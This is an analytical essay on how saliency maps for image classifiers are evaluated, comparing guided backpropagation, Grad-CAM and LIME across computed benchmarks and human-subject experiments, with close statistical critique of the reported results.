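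These arguments explain why guided maps might change only a little in the early stages of the test. They explain much less about the X-ray example, in which every weight was random, so no trained layer was left to preserve anything. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether the weights have any effect on the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

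The occlusion result for guided backpropagation is good evidence that guided maps highlight parts of the image that matter to the network in general, but weaker evidence that they highlight what matters to one class. Blurring a region mainly destroys its edges and texture, which guided maps mark and CNNs depend on for almost any class. A plain edge detector might also have done well, and would have been a useful comparison.

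*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results of the randomisation test also depend on how the random weights are drawn. Its findings still match the main pattern Adebayo and colleagues found, since all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects, and reports that explanations of one such network, EfficientDet-D0, pass.

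Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test with two changes, both of which they had presented in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One change uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise, so that speckle in a method's maps raises its score less. The other replaces similarity scores such as SSIM with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised, on the assumption that a map of a trained network should be simpler than a map of a random one.

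Guided backpropagation might do better on the complexity version than on the original. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, training removed background from the guided map, so randomising the network should bring the background back and make the map more complex. A better score would fairly reflect the filtering in guided maps, but it would not measure whether the map for "boxer" differs from the map for "tiger cat".

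### Removing pixels and retraining

Tests that cover or blur pixels produce images unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. Li, Bai and colleagues, whose benchmark appears below, show an example in which the original pixels are gradually restored to a blurred photograph of an aeroplane. The network's probability for "aeroplane" jumps from almost zero to almost one after only a few more pixels are restored.

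Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used each saliency method to rank the pixels of every image, replaced the top-ranked ones with a uniform colour in both the training and the test images, and trained a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity can't explain a loss of accuracy. If a method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after removing pixels at random.

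In tests by Hooker and colleagues, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did no better than a random choice of pixels. The tests did not include Grad-CAM, so they don't show whether it is more faithful than guided backpropagation.

The result looks very bad for guided backpropagation, but the procedure puts thin, sharp maps at a disadvantage. If a guided map traces the outline of a cat and we paint those pixels grey, the outline is still visible in grey, and a new network can learn to recognize it. Removing random pixels leaves no such outline. Pixels next to an edge also carry much of the same information as the edge itself.

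Another problem is that retraining measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks, while a user wants to know whether the original network used them. For example, a faithful map for the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow marks the snow. If we remove the snow from every image and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the animals instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map would then get a poor score even though it was right about the original network.

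### Scenes with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building images for which they know what the network ought to use. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) did this in *CLEVR-XAI*, which pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them. The same program generates the scene and the question, so it can record which objects the question concerns. Researchers can then measure how much of a map falls on those objects.

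Both methods can lose points on such a measure, for different reasons. If Grad-CAM covers an object 24 pixels wide with an even square patch 48 pixels wide, only a quarter of the heat falls on the object, even though the patch is centred perfectly. If guided backpropagation draws ten objects of the same size with equal strength, only a tenth of its map falls on the right one. With three objects, that share would be a third, and guided backpropagation would score higher than Grad-CAM. The ranking can therefore depend on the size and number of objects in the scene.

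Anyone using such scores also has to assume that the network uses the right object. That assumption is more reasonable for a scene designed to leave no shortcuts than for an ordinary photograph.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, trained two networks on the same pictures. They made the pictures by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into scenes, such as an aeroplane in front of an iceberg. The training set had about 2.6 million images, combining 53 kinds of object with 100 kinds of scene. One network learned to name the object and the other learned to name the scene. The aeroplane should matter a lot to the object network and very little to the scene network, so a good saliency map should highlight it much more for the object network.

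Li and colleagues first measured how much the average value on the pasted object differed between the two networks. Grad-CAM scored much higher on a ResNet, with a difference of 0.492 against 0.024 for guided backpropagation. But they thought the comparison was unfair, because Grad-CAM gives high values to whole regions while guided backpropagation draws thin lines on a black background. They therefore added a measure based on the share of each map that falls on the object.

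| Network | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.205 |
| VGG-16 | 0.666 | 0.630 | 0.693 |

Higher scores are better. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did worst of the five methods Li and colleagues tested, including two not shown here. On VGG-16, it did better than both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. They attribute the difference to the grid of the layer they used, which has 7 × 7 cells in ResNet-50 and 14 × 14 in VGG-16. On the coarser grid, a lot of the heat spills over the edge of the object. The pasted objects were only a third to a half the size of the scene, so this spill lowers the score a lot.

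Guided backpropagation did no better than the plain gradient on either network. Its clean lines make it much easier to read, but by this measure it is no better at distinguishing a network that uses the object from one that doesn't.

### One benchmark, several measures

Li and colleagues computed several other metrics on photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO. The table gives each metric's average over the two collections and over ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

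| Measure | Better if | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel falls on the object | High | 0.536 | 0.551 | 0.754 |
| Share of the bright area on the object | High | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.577 |
| Insertion score | High | 0.282 | 0.384 | 0.430 |
| Correlation between maps for two classes | Low | 0.461 | 0.990 | 0.013 |
| Change when the image changes slightly | Low | 0.168 | 0.041 | 0.013 |

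Grad-CAM does better than guided backpropagation in every row, but the top two rows measure localisation, not faithfulness. Guided backpropagation does poorly on those two because it marks the edges of every object, as Li and colleagues point out.

The insertion score, which tracks the class probability as pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the photograph, tests more directly whether a map reflects the model. Grad-CAM has a modest lead over guided backpropagation on this score, but some of it may come from the shape of the maps. Restoring pixels in the order given by a Grad-CAM heatmap brings back a solid piece of the object, which looks fairly natural, whereas a guided backpropagation map brings back scattered lines first. Guided backpropagation still clearly beats the plain gradient, which agrees with the occlusion result of Binder and colleagues.

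The two methods differ most in how much their maps change between classes. For each photograph, Li and colleagues made one map for the class the network considered most likely and one for the class it considered least likely. With guided backpropagation, the two maps had an average correlation of 0.99. In one example, the maps for "cat" and "bed" were almost identical. This is strong evidence that guided backpropagation can't explain a choice between classes. Grad-CAM's maps had a near-zero correlation, but this is less conclusive evidence in its favour. Li and colleagues treat a low correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and random noise would also produce one.

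Stability, in the last row, is the least informative measure. A small change to a photograph hardly moves its edges, so any method that draws edges will be stable whether or not it reflects the network. Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed with the size of the disturbance. Kares and colleagues later computed seven metrics for maps that they also showed to people, so their results can be used to check whether such scores predict how useful a map is.

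Li and colleagues then tried using the heatmaps to find faults in a network. They looked for photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly and with high confidence, where the Grad-CAM heatmap had a good insertion score but its hottest point lay outside the object. In some of these, the network had labelled the photograph "person" but the heatmap highlighted a horse or a motorbike. If the heatmaps were right, the network should also label some photographs "person" when they show only motorbikes, and Li and colleagues found photographs where it did. They picked these examples by hand and don't report how often such predictions failed. Still, this is better evidence than a heatmap that looks sensible, because the network's behaviour on other photographs could have contradicted the heatmap.

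## The first experiments with people: naming the class and rating two models

A map can do well on computed tests and still be useless to the person looking at it. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid small amounts to do short tasks. In the naming experiment, workers looked at a map and said which of two classes it showed. In the rating experiment, they looked at maps from two networks and said which network seemed more reasonable.

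Both experiments compared guided backpropagation with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Neither tested the heatmap alone, so they can show what it adds to guided backpropagation, but not whether guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM helps people more by itself.

### Naming the class

For the naming experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with exactly two labelled categories, such as a horse and a person. They used two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet (the eight-layer CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012), and trained both further on PASCAL photographs. They then made four maps for each of 90 photograph-category pairs: a deconvnet map, a guided backpropagation map, and each of these multiplied by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

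Workers saw a map without the original photograph. The screen pictured in the 2016 version of the paper has the question "What do you see?" and two possible answers, the two categories in the photograph. Each of the 360 maps got nine answers, so the 43 workers gave 3,240 in total, or about 75 each.

| Map | Correct answers | Number out of 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 360 |
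| Deconvnet | 53.33% | 432 |
| Deconvnet × Grad-CAM | 60.37% | 489 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | 496 |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages. The later journal version by Selvaraju and colleagues gives the same four percentages as the 2016 version. The 2017 conference version differs only in giving 61.23% for the deconvnet with Grad-CAM, which is probably a copying mistake because Guided Grad-CAM has exactly the same figure.

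Selvaraju and colleagues write that Grad-CAM improved human performance by 16.79%. That figure is the percentage-point gap between guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. No worker saw the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, so the figure doesn't measure how much the heatmap helps on its own.

### Worse than guessing

Workers chose between two answers, so they would have been right half the time by guessing. With guided backpropagation, they were right 44.44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless answers pull the average towards 50%.

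The question may be part of the reason. Guided maps tend to show every object in the photograph, so the correct answer to "What do you see?" would often have been "both", but the workers couldn't choose that. They probably picked whichever object stood out more.

Suppose a photograph shows a rider on a horse, the guided map looks the same for either class, and seven of the nine workers answer "person" while two answer "horse". Accuracy is then 78% if the researchers made the map for "person", but only 22% if they made it for "horse". Overall accuracy could therefore fall below 50% if the researchers happened to pick the less prominent object more often.

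Whether this could have happened depends on how Selvaraju and colleagues chose the categories, and their account differs between versions of the paper. In the 2016 version, they say they made maps for one of the two categories in each photograph. In the conference version, they say they made maps for both. If they made maps for both categories in every photograph, a preference for the prominent object would cancel out. In the example, the workers would get 9 of 18 answers right, or 50%.

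The low figure could also be partly due to chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of independent answers. With p close to one half and n = 810, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. The result for guided backpropagation is 5.6 points below 50%, so it would be hard to put down to chance.

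But the 810 answers were probably not independent, since nine people looking at the same confusing map will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, nine ratings of a map carry no more information than one. Then n is 90, the margin grows to about 10 points, and guessing could easily produce 44.44%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If r is the correlation between two ratings of the same map, the 810 ratings are worth about as much as

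810 / (1 + 8r)

independent ones. At r = 0.2 that is about 312, and the margin is 5.6 points, so even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes would be enough to explain the result. However, this explanation also works less well if the experiment included both categories of every photograph, because the shared mistakes would then mostly cancel.

Selvaraju and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures and do not discuss why one of them is below 50%. The guided maps probably gave workers no useful information about the class, but these results are not enough to conclude that the maps misled them. We would expect a result near 50% from maps that hardly change with the class.

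For the same reason, the experiment only weakly supports the researchers' other conclusion that the deconvnet is more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation. The deconvnet's 53.33% is within 3.4 points of guessing. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from guided backpropagation scoring below 50%, which is the part of the result that most needs explaining. The conclusion may still be true, since Nie and colleagues found that deconvnet maps changed slightly more between classes than guided maps did in a trained VGG-16.

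### How much the heatmap helped

The evidence that the heatmap helped is much stronger. The table shows the gain from multiplying each kind of map by the heatmap, with 95% margins of error under the two extreme assumptions about the ratings.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Margin if all ratings are independent | Margin if nine ratings count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation → Guided Grad-CAM | 16.8 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
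| Deconvnet → deconvnet × Grad-CAM | 7.0 | 4.8 | 14.4 |

The gain for guided backpropagation is larger than its margin of error, even under the pessimistic assumption. The margins are also a little too wide, because they treat the two conditions as separate samples when both used the same photographs and categories. The deconvnet also improved, but that gain is less certain.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because about 5.6 of the 16.8 points only bring people up to the level of guessing. If people really did no better or worse than guessing with the guided maps, the heatmap added about 11 points.

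Even with Guided Grad-CAM, the workers were wrong 39% of the time on a question with two possible answers. We can get a feel for this by supposing that a worker either recognises the class or guesses. If the worker recognises it in a share s of cases, then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 2

and an accuracy of 61.23% gives s = 22%. On this simple picture, the workers could tell which class the map showed in fewer than one case in four.

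That is surprisingly low for a map that seems to separate the cat from the dog cleanly in the paper's opening figure. One likely reason is that objects in PASCAL photographs often overlap. When a rider sits on a horse, for example, a coarse patch of heat over one will cover part of the other, and after multiplication the map would show lines from both. The experiment also pooled maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the researchers don't give separate accuracies. Some workers may also have been careless, and the paper describes no screening for this.

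The two products differed by only seven correct answers out of 810, although the guided and deconvnet maps alone were nine percentage points apart. This suggests that the heatmap determined how well people could name the class, and that the choice of line drawing made little difference. We would expect this if nearly all of the product's dependence on the class comes from Grad-CAM.

The lines may still have been necessary for this task. Workers didn't see the photograph, so they needed a map that singled out one object and let them recognise it. Without the photograph, a Grad-CAM heatmap is a coloured blob, and nobody could tell whether it stood for a horse or a person. With the photograph underneath, which is how people normally see a heatmap, the task might have been easy. Plain Grad-CAM could then have beaten Guided Grad-CAM by a wide margin, but we can't tell from this experiment.

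It also can't show that the lines have to come from guided backpropagation. Multiplying the heatmap by the output of a simple edge detector, or by the photograph itself, would also produce a recognisable object in the right place. If workers did just as well with those pictures, the guided map would add only a drawing of the object, which can be made without the network.

### Rating two networks

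In the rating experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell from their maps which of two networks was better. They again used VGG-16 and AlexNet, which scored 79.09 and 69.20 mAP on PASCAL.

mAP stands for mean average precision. Average precision measures how well a network ranks photographs for one category. It suits PASCAL better than counting how often the network's top answer is right, because a PASCAL photograph can contain several categories. To compute it for dogs, you sort all the test photographs by their "dog" score and go down the list. At each photograph that contains a dog, you note what share of the photographs so far contain one, and then you average those shares.

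For example, suppose the list has five photographs and the ones with dogs are in places 1, 2 and 4. The shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 92%. A perfect ranking would put all three dogs at the top and score 100%. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all 20 categories. (The 2007 PASCAL competition averaged the shares in a slightly different way.) VGG-16's higher score of 79.09 therefore means that it was clearly better than AlexNet at ranking photographs that contain an object above those that don't, not that it labelled 79% of photographs correctly.

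The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers couldn't pick the better network by noticing which one was right. Each worker saw one map from each network and the name of the object both had predicted. The researchers called the networks robots and asked, "Which robot is more reasonable?" Workers could rate either robot as clearly or slightly more reasonable, or rate the two as equal.

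A "clearly" answer in favour of VGG-16 scored 2 and a "slightly" answer scored 1. "Equally reasonable" scored 0, and answers in favour of AlexNet scored −1 or −2. VGG-16 was the first robot about half the time, so a worker who always chose the first robot would average about zero, as would one who answered at random.

Fifty-four workers took part. In every version of the paper, VGG-16's average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

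### What the scores mean

Both averages are well above zero, in favour of the better network. The researchers don't report how much the answers varied, but we can estimate a limit. The spread around an average of 1.00 is widest when three quarters of the answers are 2 and one quarter are −2. Even then, if each of the 54 workers counted only once, the margin of error would be about 0.46. Unless the researchers used very few photographs, workers did find VGG-16's maps more reasonable.

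In the same example, an average score of 1.00 could mean that every worker found VGG-16 slightly more reasonable, that half found it clearly more reasonable and the other half saw no difference, or that a quarter strongly preferred the worse network and the rest strongly preferred VGG-16. These are very different results for someone who wants to use maps to choose a network. The paper doesn't give the share of answers that favoured VGG-16, which would have been the most useful figure.

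The advantage of Guided Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation, 0.27 on a scale from −2 to 2, is much less certain. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1, the researchers would have needed about 105 independent answers for each method to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. They may well have had more, but they report neither the number of answers nor the number of photographs, and answers from the same worker or about the same photograph are unlikely to be independent.

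Selvaraju and colleagues also slightly overstate the result in the short workshop paper, where they say that with Guided Grad-CAM people rated VGG-16 as clearly more reliable. The score of 1.27 is much closer to 1 ("slightly") than to 2 ("clearly"). In the longer versions, they say only that the score is closer to "clearly" than the score for guided backpropagation is.

### Preferring the better-looking map

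With guided backpropagation, workers couldn't tell which class a map was for in the first experiment, yet in the second they preferred the better network's maps almost as strongly as they did with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class, so the workers must have been responding mostly to something other than the evidence each network used for its answer.

One possible explanation is sharpness. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and moves them four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's has filters 3 pixels wide and moves them one pixel at a time. Since a guided map consists of overlapping copies of the first layer's filters, VGG-16's maps should have finer lines. A worker who chose the clearer map would then favour VGG-16 on every photograph.

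In the small comparison by Grün and colleagues, the more accurate networks produced clearer maps. If that held generally, a clearer map might be a useful clue that a network is accurate. But engineers choose the width of the first layer's filters before training, so an inaccurate network with small filters would also produce maps with fine lines.

These explanations would be fairly easy to tell apart. Replacing the weights in VGG-16's top layers with random ones would ruin its accuracy but should hardly change its guided maps, judging by the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. If workers still found this broken VGG-16 more reasonable than a working AlexNet, their original preference would be no evidence of which network was better.

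The heatmap could have given workers a better clue, because they knew the object's name and could check whether the highlighted region contained it. The localisation errors Selvaraju and colleagues report for Grad-CAM on ImageNet imply that, when the label was right, the box was also right about 62% of the time for VGG-16 and 57% for AlexNet. VGG-16's heatmaps were therefore slightly more likely to fall on the right object, which may explain part of the extra 0.27. Even so, workers could only judge whether the visualisation matched their own idea of which parts of the image a good network would use.

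The largest problem is that the experiment compared only one pair of networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. More workers and more photographs would make the two averages more precise, but the averages would still apply only to that pair. To show that maps generally help people find the better network, the researchers would have needed to test many pairs, including some where the less accurate network produces the sharper maps.

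The researchers had already trained another pair of networks that would have made a good test. Both told doctors from nurses and were based on VGG-16, so their filters were the same width and their maps should have been about equally sharp. The first network was biased, and the retrained one was more accurate. If workers had preferred the retrained network after seeing only maps for correct predictions, that would have been much stronger evidence that the workers had noticed a real fault. The test would also have been closer to a situation where maps are useful, because the biased network had done well on its validation images. A developer can learn that VGG-16 is better than AlexNet without maps, by running both on labelled photographs.

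### From a rating to trust

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from the rating experiment that the maps, which explain individual predictions, can help users place trust in a model that generalises better. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that on average people who saw maps from these two networks rated the more accurate one higher, even though both had given the same correct answers.

A relative rating doesn't show how much workers trust either network. A worker could find VGG-16 clearly more reasonable than AlexNet and still not want to rely on it for anything important. Another might trust both completely and answer "equally reasonable". If both networks were poor, picking the better one would not make it safe to use.

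The word "individual" could also mislead, because the scores are averages over many answers. They don't show that a single user looking at a single pair of maps would usually choose correctly.

The workers also did not have to rely on the networks. They did not use the predictions to make decisions and, as the experiment is described, they lost nothing by choosing the worse network. Every prediction they saw was correct, so they never had reason to reject one. Judging when to rely on a model includes noticing when it is wrong, and a map that makes every prediction look convincing would be harmful in those cases. Guided Grad-CAM might help people notice errors or might make the errors more persuasive, and the rating experiment does not show which is more likely.

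To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to show workers a mix of right and wrong predictions, hide the correct labels, and let them decide whether to accept each prediction. They could then have compared how often workers accepted wrong predictions with a guided map, a heatmap, the product of the two, and no map. Neither experiment had a group that worked without a map, so the better scores for Guided Grad-CAM don't show that people did better than they would have with only the photograph and the network's answer.

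## The 2025 experiment that compared the two methods directly

In a study released in April 2025, Kares and colleagues gave one group of people Grad-CAM heatmaps, a second group guided backpropagation maps and a third group LIME maps, and compared how well each group could predict a classifier's behaviour. The Grad-CAM heatmaps were plain ones, which Selvaraju and colleagues never showed their workers.

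LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without gradients. It divides a photograph into segments, hides random sets of them, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the class probability based on which segments are visible, and highlights the segments with the largest weights.

The study may never have gone through peer review. The journal articles listed on first author Felix Kares's staff page at Saarland University include two from 2026, but not this study. A conference version could still exist. There doesn't seem to be a published reply or an independent replication.

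### What the participants did

All participants had at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent and a background in information and communication technology. About half had no experience with saliency maps. There were 168 participants after exclusions according to the methods section, but the analyses include 166.

Each person read an explanation of one kind of map, answered three multiple-choice questions about it, and did two practice rounds and twelve real ones. In each round they saw three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its map below it, and estimated what percentage of photographs in that class the classifier gets right. They then judged which of six more photographs from the class the classifier would label correctly. This last part was identical in all three groups, so people had to apply what they had learned from the three maps to new photographs.

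The classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, and the researchers chose the twelve classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000.

The explanation also gave participants a rule for judging the classifier. The classifier is probably working well if the important areas cover distinctive features of the animal, such as its face, but may be working badly if they cover something else. One of the multiple-choice questions tested whether participants had learned this rule.

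The study therefore mostly measures how well that rule works with each kind of map. Guided backpropagation outlines the main object almost regardless of what the network's top layers do, so the rule will rate nearly every class highly. A Grad-CAM heatmap can move off the object, so the rule can at least give different answers for strong and weak classes. This is a plausible reason for Grad-CAM to do better, though the experiment doesn't test it.

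### Grad-CAM's small lead

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.08 | 20.28 | 21.31 |
| Share of wrong judgements about new photographs | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

On the first measure, guided backpropagation users were off by 2.20 points more than Grad-CAM users (95% interval 0.16 to 4.24, p = .03). The interval is consistent with a difference anywhere from negligible to about four points.

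The published intervals also imply that scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Grad-CAM user would outscore a randomly chosen guided backpropagation user about 62% of the time. That is a real advantage if it holds up, but most of the variation between people is unrelated to which map they saw.

The second measure gives even weaker evidence of a difference. Each person made 72 judgements about new photographs and got about 27 wrong with Grad-CAM and 28 with guided backpropagation. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about one fewer error with guided backpropagation to about four more, and the p-value is .12. Kares and colleagues correctly report that they found no significant difference here.

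The p-value of .03 does not survive the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, which divides .05 by the number of comparisons. A correction is needed because the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to get a p-value below .05 by luck. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were compared on two measures of ability, which lowers the threshold to .025. Counting all six comparisons of ability, from three pairs of groups on two measures, lowers it to about .008.

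A less strict correction is reasonable if we look only at the accuracy estimates. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME on that measure is much firmer, with a p-value of about .001 judging by its interval. If those two groups really differ, guided backpropagation can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining comparisons can be a false alarm. Each can then keep the ordinary threshold of .05, and Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation meets it with a p-value of .03. But this no longer works once we count the judgements about new photographs as a second chance to find a difference, so I'd treat that lead as little more than suggestive.

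The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the maps. Judging from the widths of the published intervals, the Grad-CAM group had about 47 people, the guided backpropagation group 50 and the LIME group 69. The survey software assigned people at random, but then removed anyone who failed the multiple-choice questions twice. If more people failed after reading about Grad-CAM, those who stayed in that group would have been more careful on average. This would fit the results, since the smallest group did best and the largest did worst. However, random assignment alone would produce group sizes this uneven about one time in thirteen, so the removals may not have caused the difference in size.

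The accuracy measure also mixes the ability to estimate how often the classifier is right overall with the ability to recognize which classes it handles worse. Suppose the classifier is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on three classes. Someone who answers 80% for each is off by about 7 points on average, despite seeing no difference between the classes. Someone who answers 70%, 60% and 50% ranks them perfectly but is off by 20 points. If Grad-CAM heatmaps made people more (or less) optimistic about the classifier overall, their error could have fallen without the maps helping them identify the weak classes. Comparing each person's ranking of the twelve classes with the true ranking would have measured the second ability separately.

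All participants saw the same twelve classes, so the interval of 0.16 to 4.24 reflects chance variation in which people took part, but not in which classes the researchers drew. A few classes with unusually helpful heatmaps could produce the whole difference.

### Would people have done better by ignoring the maps?

An error rate of 37% to 40% is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, though Kares and colleagues describe this performance as only slightly above chance. Random guessing is too low a baseline, because the classifier is right much more often than it is wrong. A person who ignored the maps and answered "correct" for every photograph would also have an error rate well below 50%.

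The standard PyTorch version of ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. If the 72 photographs in the experiment were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would make about 17 mistakes (24%) instead of 27, far fewer than the average in every group.

We can't be sure of this, because the appendix reproduces the instructions and example screens but not the classifier's results on the 72 photographs. Always answering "correct" would beat the average Grad-CAM user if the classifier got at least 46 of them right, or 64%. That seems likely for a random selection, though with only twelve classes an unlucky draw is possible. The strategy would do worse if the researchers deliberately included extra mistakes.

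Another simple strategy comes close to what people actually scored. Suppose someone has a rough idea that the classifier is right about three quarters of the time, and answers "correct" for a random three quarters of the photographs. With a classifier that is right 76% of the time, the error rate is

0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.37

This is the Grad-CAM group's score. Participants may not have answered this way, but we can't take their 37% error rate as evidence that they learned anything about individual photographs from the maps.

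The accuracy estimates have the same problem. If the true accuracies of the twelve classes were spread evenly between 40% and 100%, a person who answered 70% every time would be off by 15 points on average, less than the Grad-CAM group's average error of 18 points. The real accuracies may have been spread more widely, in which case a fixed answer would do worse.

The experiment had no group that saw the photographs without maps, so we don't know whether Grad-CAM helped people, guided backpropagation misled them, or both maps made people perform worse and Grad-CAM did less harm. Any of these could explain the 2.20-point difference. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of experiments with saliency maps, found that the choice of comparison matters a lot and that factors related to the explanation method had surprisingly little effect on people's performance.

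### The photograph under the heatmap

Kares and colleagues presented the maps differently to the three groups. They laid the Grad-CAM heatmap over a clearly visible copy of the photograph. The photograph was only faintly visible in the LIME maps, and the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them.

This is how people usually display each method, but it makes the comparison hard to interpret. A Grad-CAM user could see at once that the red patch covered an ostrich's head, while a guided backpropagation user had to look back and forth between a grey drawing and the photograph above it. The instructions told people to check whether the important areas covered the right features, so making this check easier could have improved their estimates.

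Kares and colleagues acknowledge the problem and placed the original photograph directly above each map to reduce it. They also suggest that the effect may be small, because people's ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't favor any method. This second argument is weak. The accuracy estimates differed, whether because of the maps or the display, but the ratings showed no detectable difference, so they are a poor guide to whether the display affected ability.

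*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) provides independent evidence that display matters for this kind of judgement. It tested how well people judge whether a saliency map lines up with an object, which is close to what participants in the 2025 experiment had to do under the rule in their instructions. Both the design of the display and the qualities of the maps affected how people saw the maps.

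The LIME results are weak evidence that the visible photograph doesn't explain everything. If it did, LIME users, who saw a faint photograph, should have performed between the other two groups. Instead, they did slightly worse than guided backpropagation users. But that difference could easily be chance (p = .27), and LIME's maps differ from the others in many other ways.

A better experiment would show both methods in both formats. Half of the Grad-CAM group would see the coloured patch beside the photograph instead of on top of it, and half of the guided backpropagation group would see the lines drawn over the photograph. If guided backpropagation helped people as much as Grad-CAM when its lines were on the photograph, the practical advice would be to change the display rather than the method. The existing comparison is still relevant to someone choosing between the maps as software normally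 draws them, because the display comes with the method.

The instructions may also have put guided backpropagation at a disadvantage. According to them, bright areas were important and dark areas were not. But in the usual grey relief, a dark line marks a negative value, not an unimportant area. If the experiment used that kind of picture, the instructions were slightly wrong.

### Trust and satisfaction

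After the twelve rounds, participants rated their satisfaction with the maps, their trust in the maps, their trust in the classifier and how trustworthy they thought the classifier was. All four scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Grad-CAM average | Difference with guided backpropagation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | −0.07 | −0.30 to 0.17 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | −0.01 | −0.36 to 0.33 |
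| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | −0.03 | −0.39 to 0.34 |
| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.74 | −0.07 | −0.33 to 0.19 |

None of the differences was close to significant, and LIME's ratings were similar. The intervals rule out differences as large as half a point, but not small ones.

This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that ratings and ability tests give different results for the maps. Grad-CAM led by about 0.43 standard deviations in the accuracy estimates. A lead of the same relative size in satisfaction would be about a quarter of a point, which is inside the interval. The data therefore don't show that the two kinds of measure conflict, because Grad-CAM's lead may be about as large in the ratings as in the ability test, in a study too small to detect it.

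The average satisfaction is more revealing than the differences. People rated the maps about 4 out of 5 on a satisfaction scale that includes the statement that the maps are useful for evaluating the classifier. Before the real rounds, 96% had agreed that they understood how to use the maps for this purpose. They then misjudged more than a third of the new photographs, so people can evidently feel able to use a saliency map without being very good at it.

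The three groups trusted the classifier equally, which is a good sign because they all judged the same ResNet-50, and the style of picture shouldn't have made people trust it more. But the study can't show whether they trusted it by the right amount. To test that, the researchers would have needed at least one much better or much worse classifier, to see whether trust rose and fell with quality.

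### Seven computed scores

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps from the experiment with seven metrics that need no participants. Three of these, deletion, insertion and monotonicity, are meant to measure faithfulness. Monotonicity involves restoring pixels, like insertion, but it measures how closely the class probability correlates with the map's values.

Average sensitivity measures how robust a map is to slight changes in the photograph. The energy pointing game measures localisation by calculating the share of the map's total value that falls inside boxes around the object. Entropy and sparseness measure how concentrated a map is.

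| Metric | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | High | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Low | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | High | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game | High | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Entropy | Low | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | Low, according to the paper | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |

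On the paper's reading, guided backpropagation wins four of the seven, Grad-CAM wins insertion and sparseness, and LIME narrowly wins sensitivity.

The split between insertion and deletion probably comes largely from the shapes of the maps. Insertion tends to favour solid patches, as in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The deletion test first removes the thin lines that guided backpropagation highlights all over the object. This destroys the object's texture and adds many new black edges, which could make the probability collapse quickly even if the lines weren't especially important to the class.

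Guided backpropagation's lead in localisation is more surprising, since Li and colleagues found the opposite on PASCAL VOC and COCO. Kares and colleagues suggest that the choice of photographs and metrics may explain why their results differ from earlier ones. For localisation, the photographs seem the more likely reason, because those in ImageNet mostly show one kind of object, so outlining everything in the picture does little harm to a method's score.

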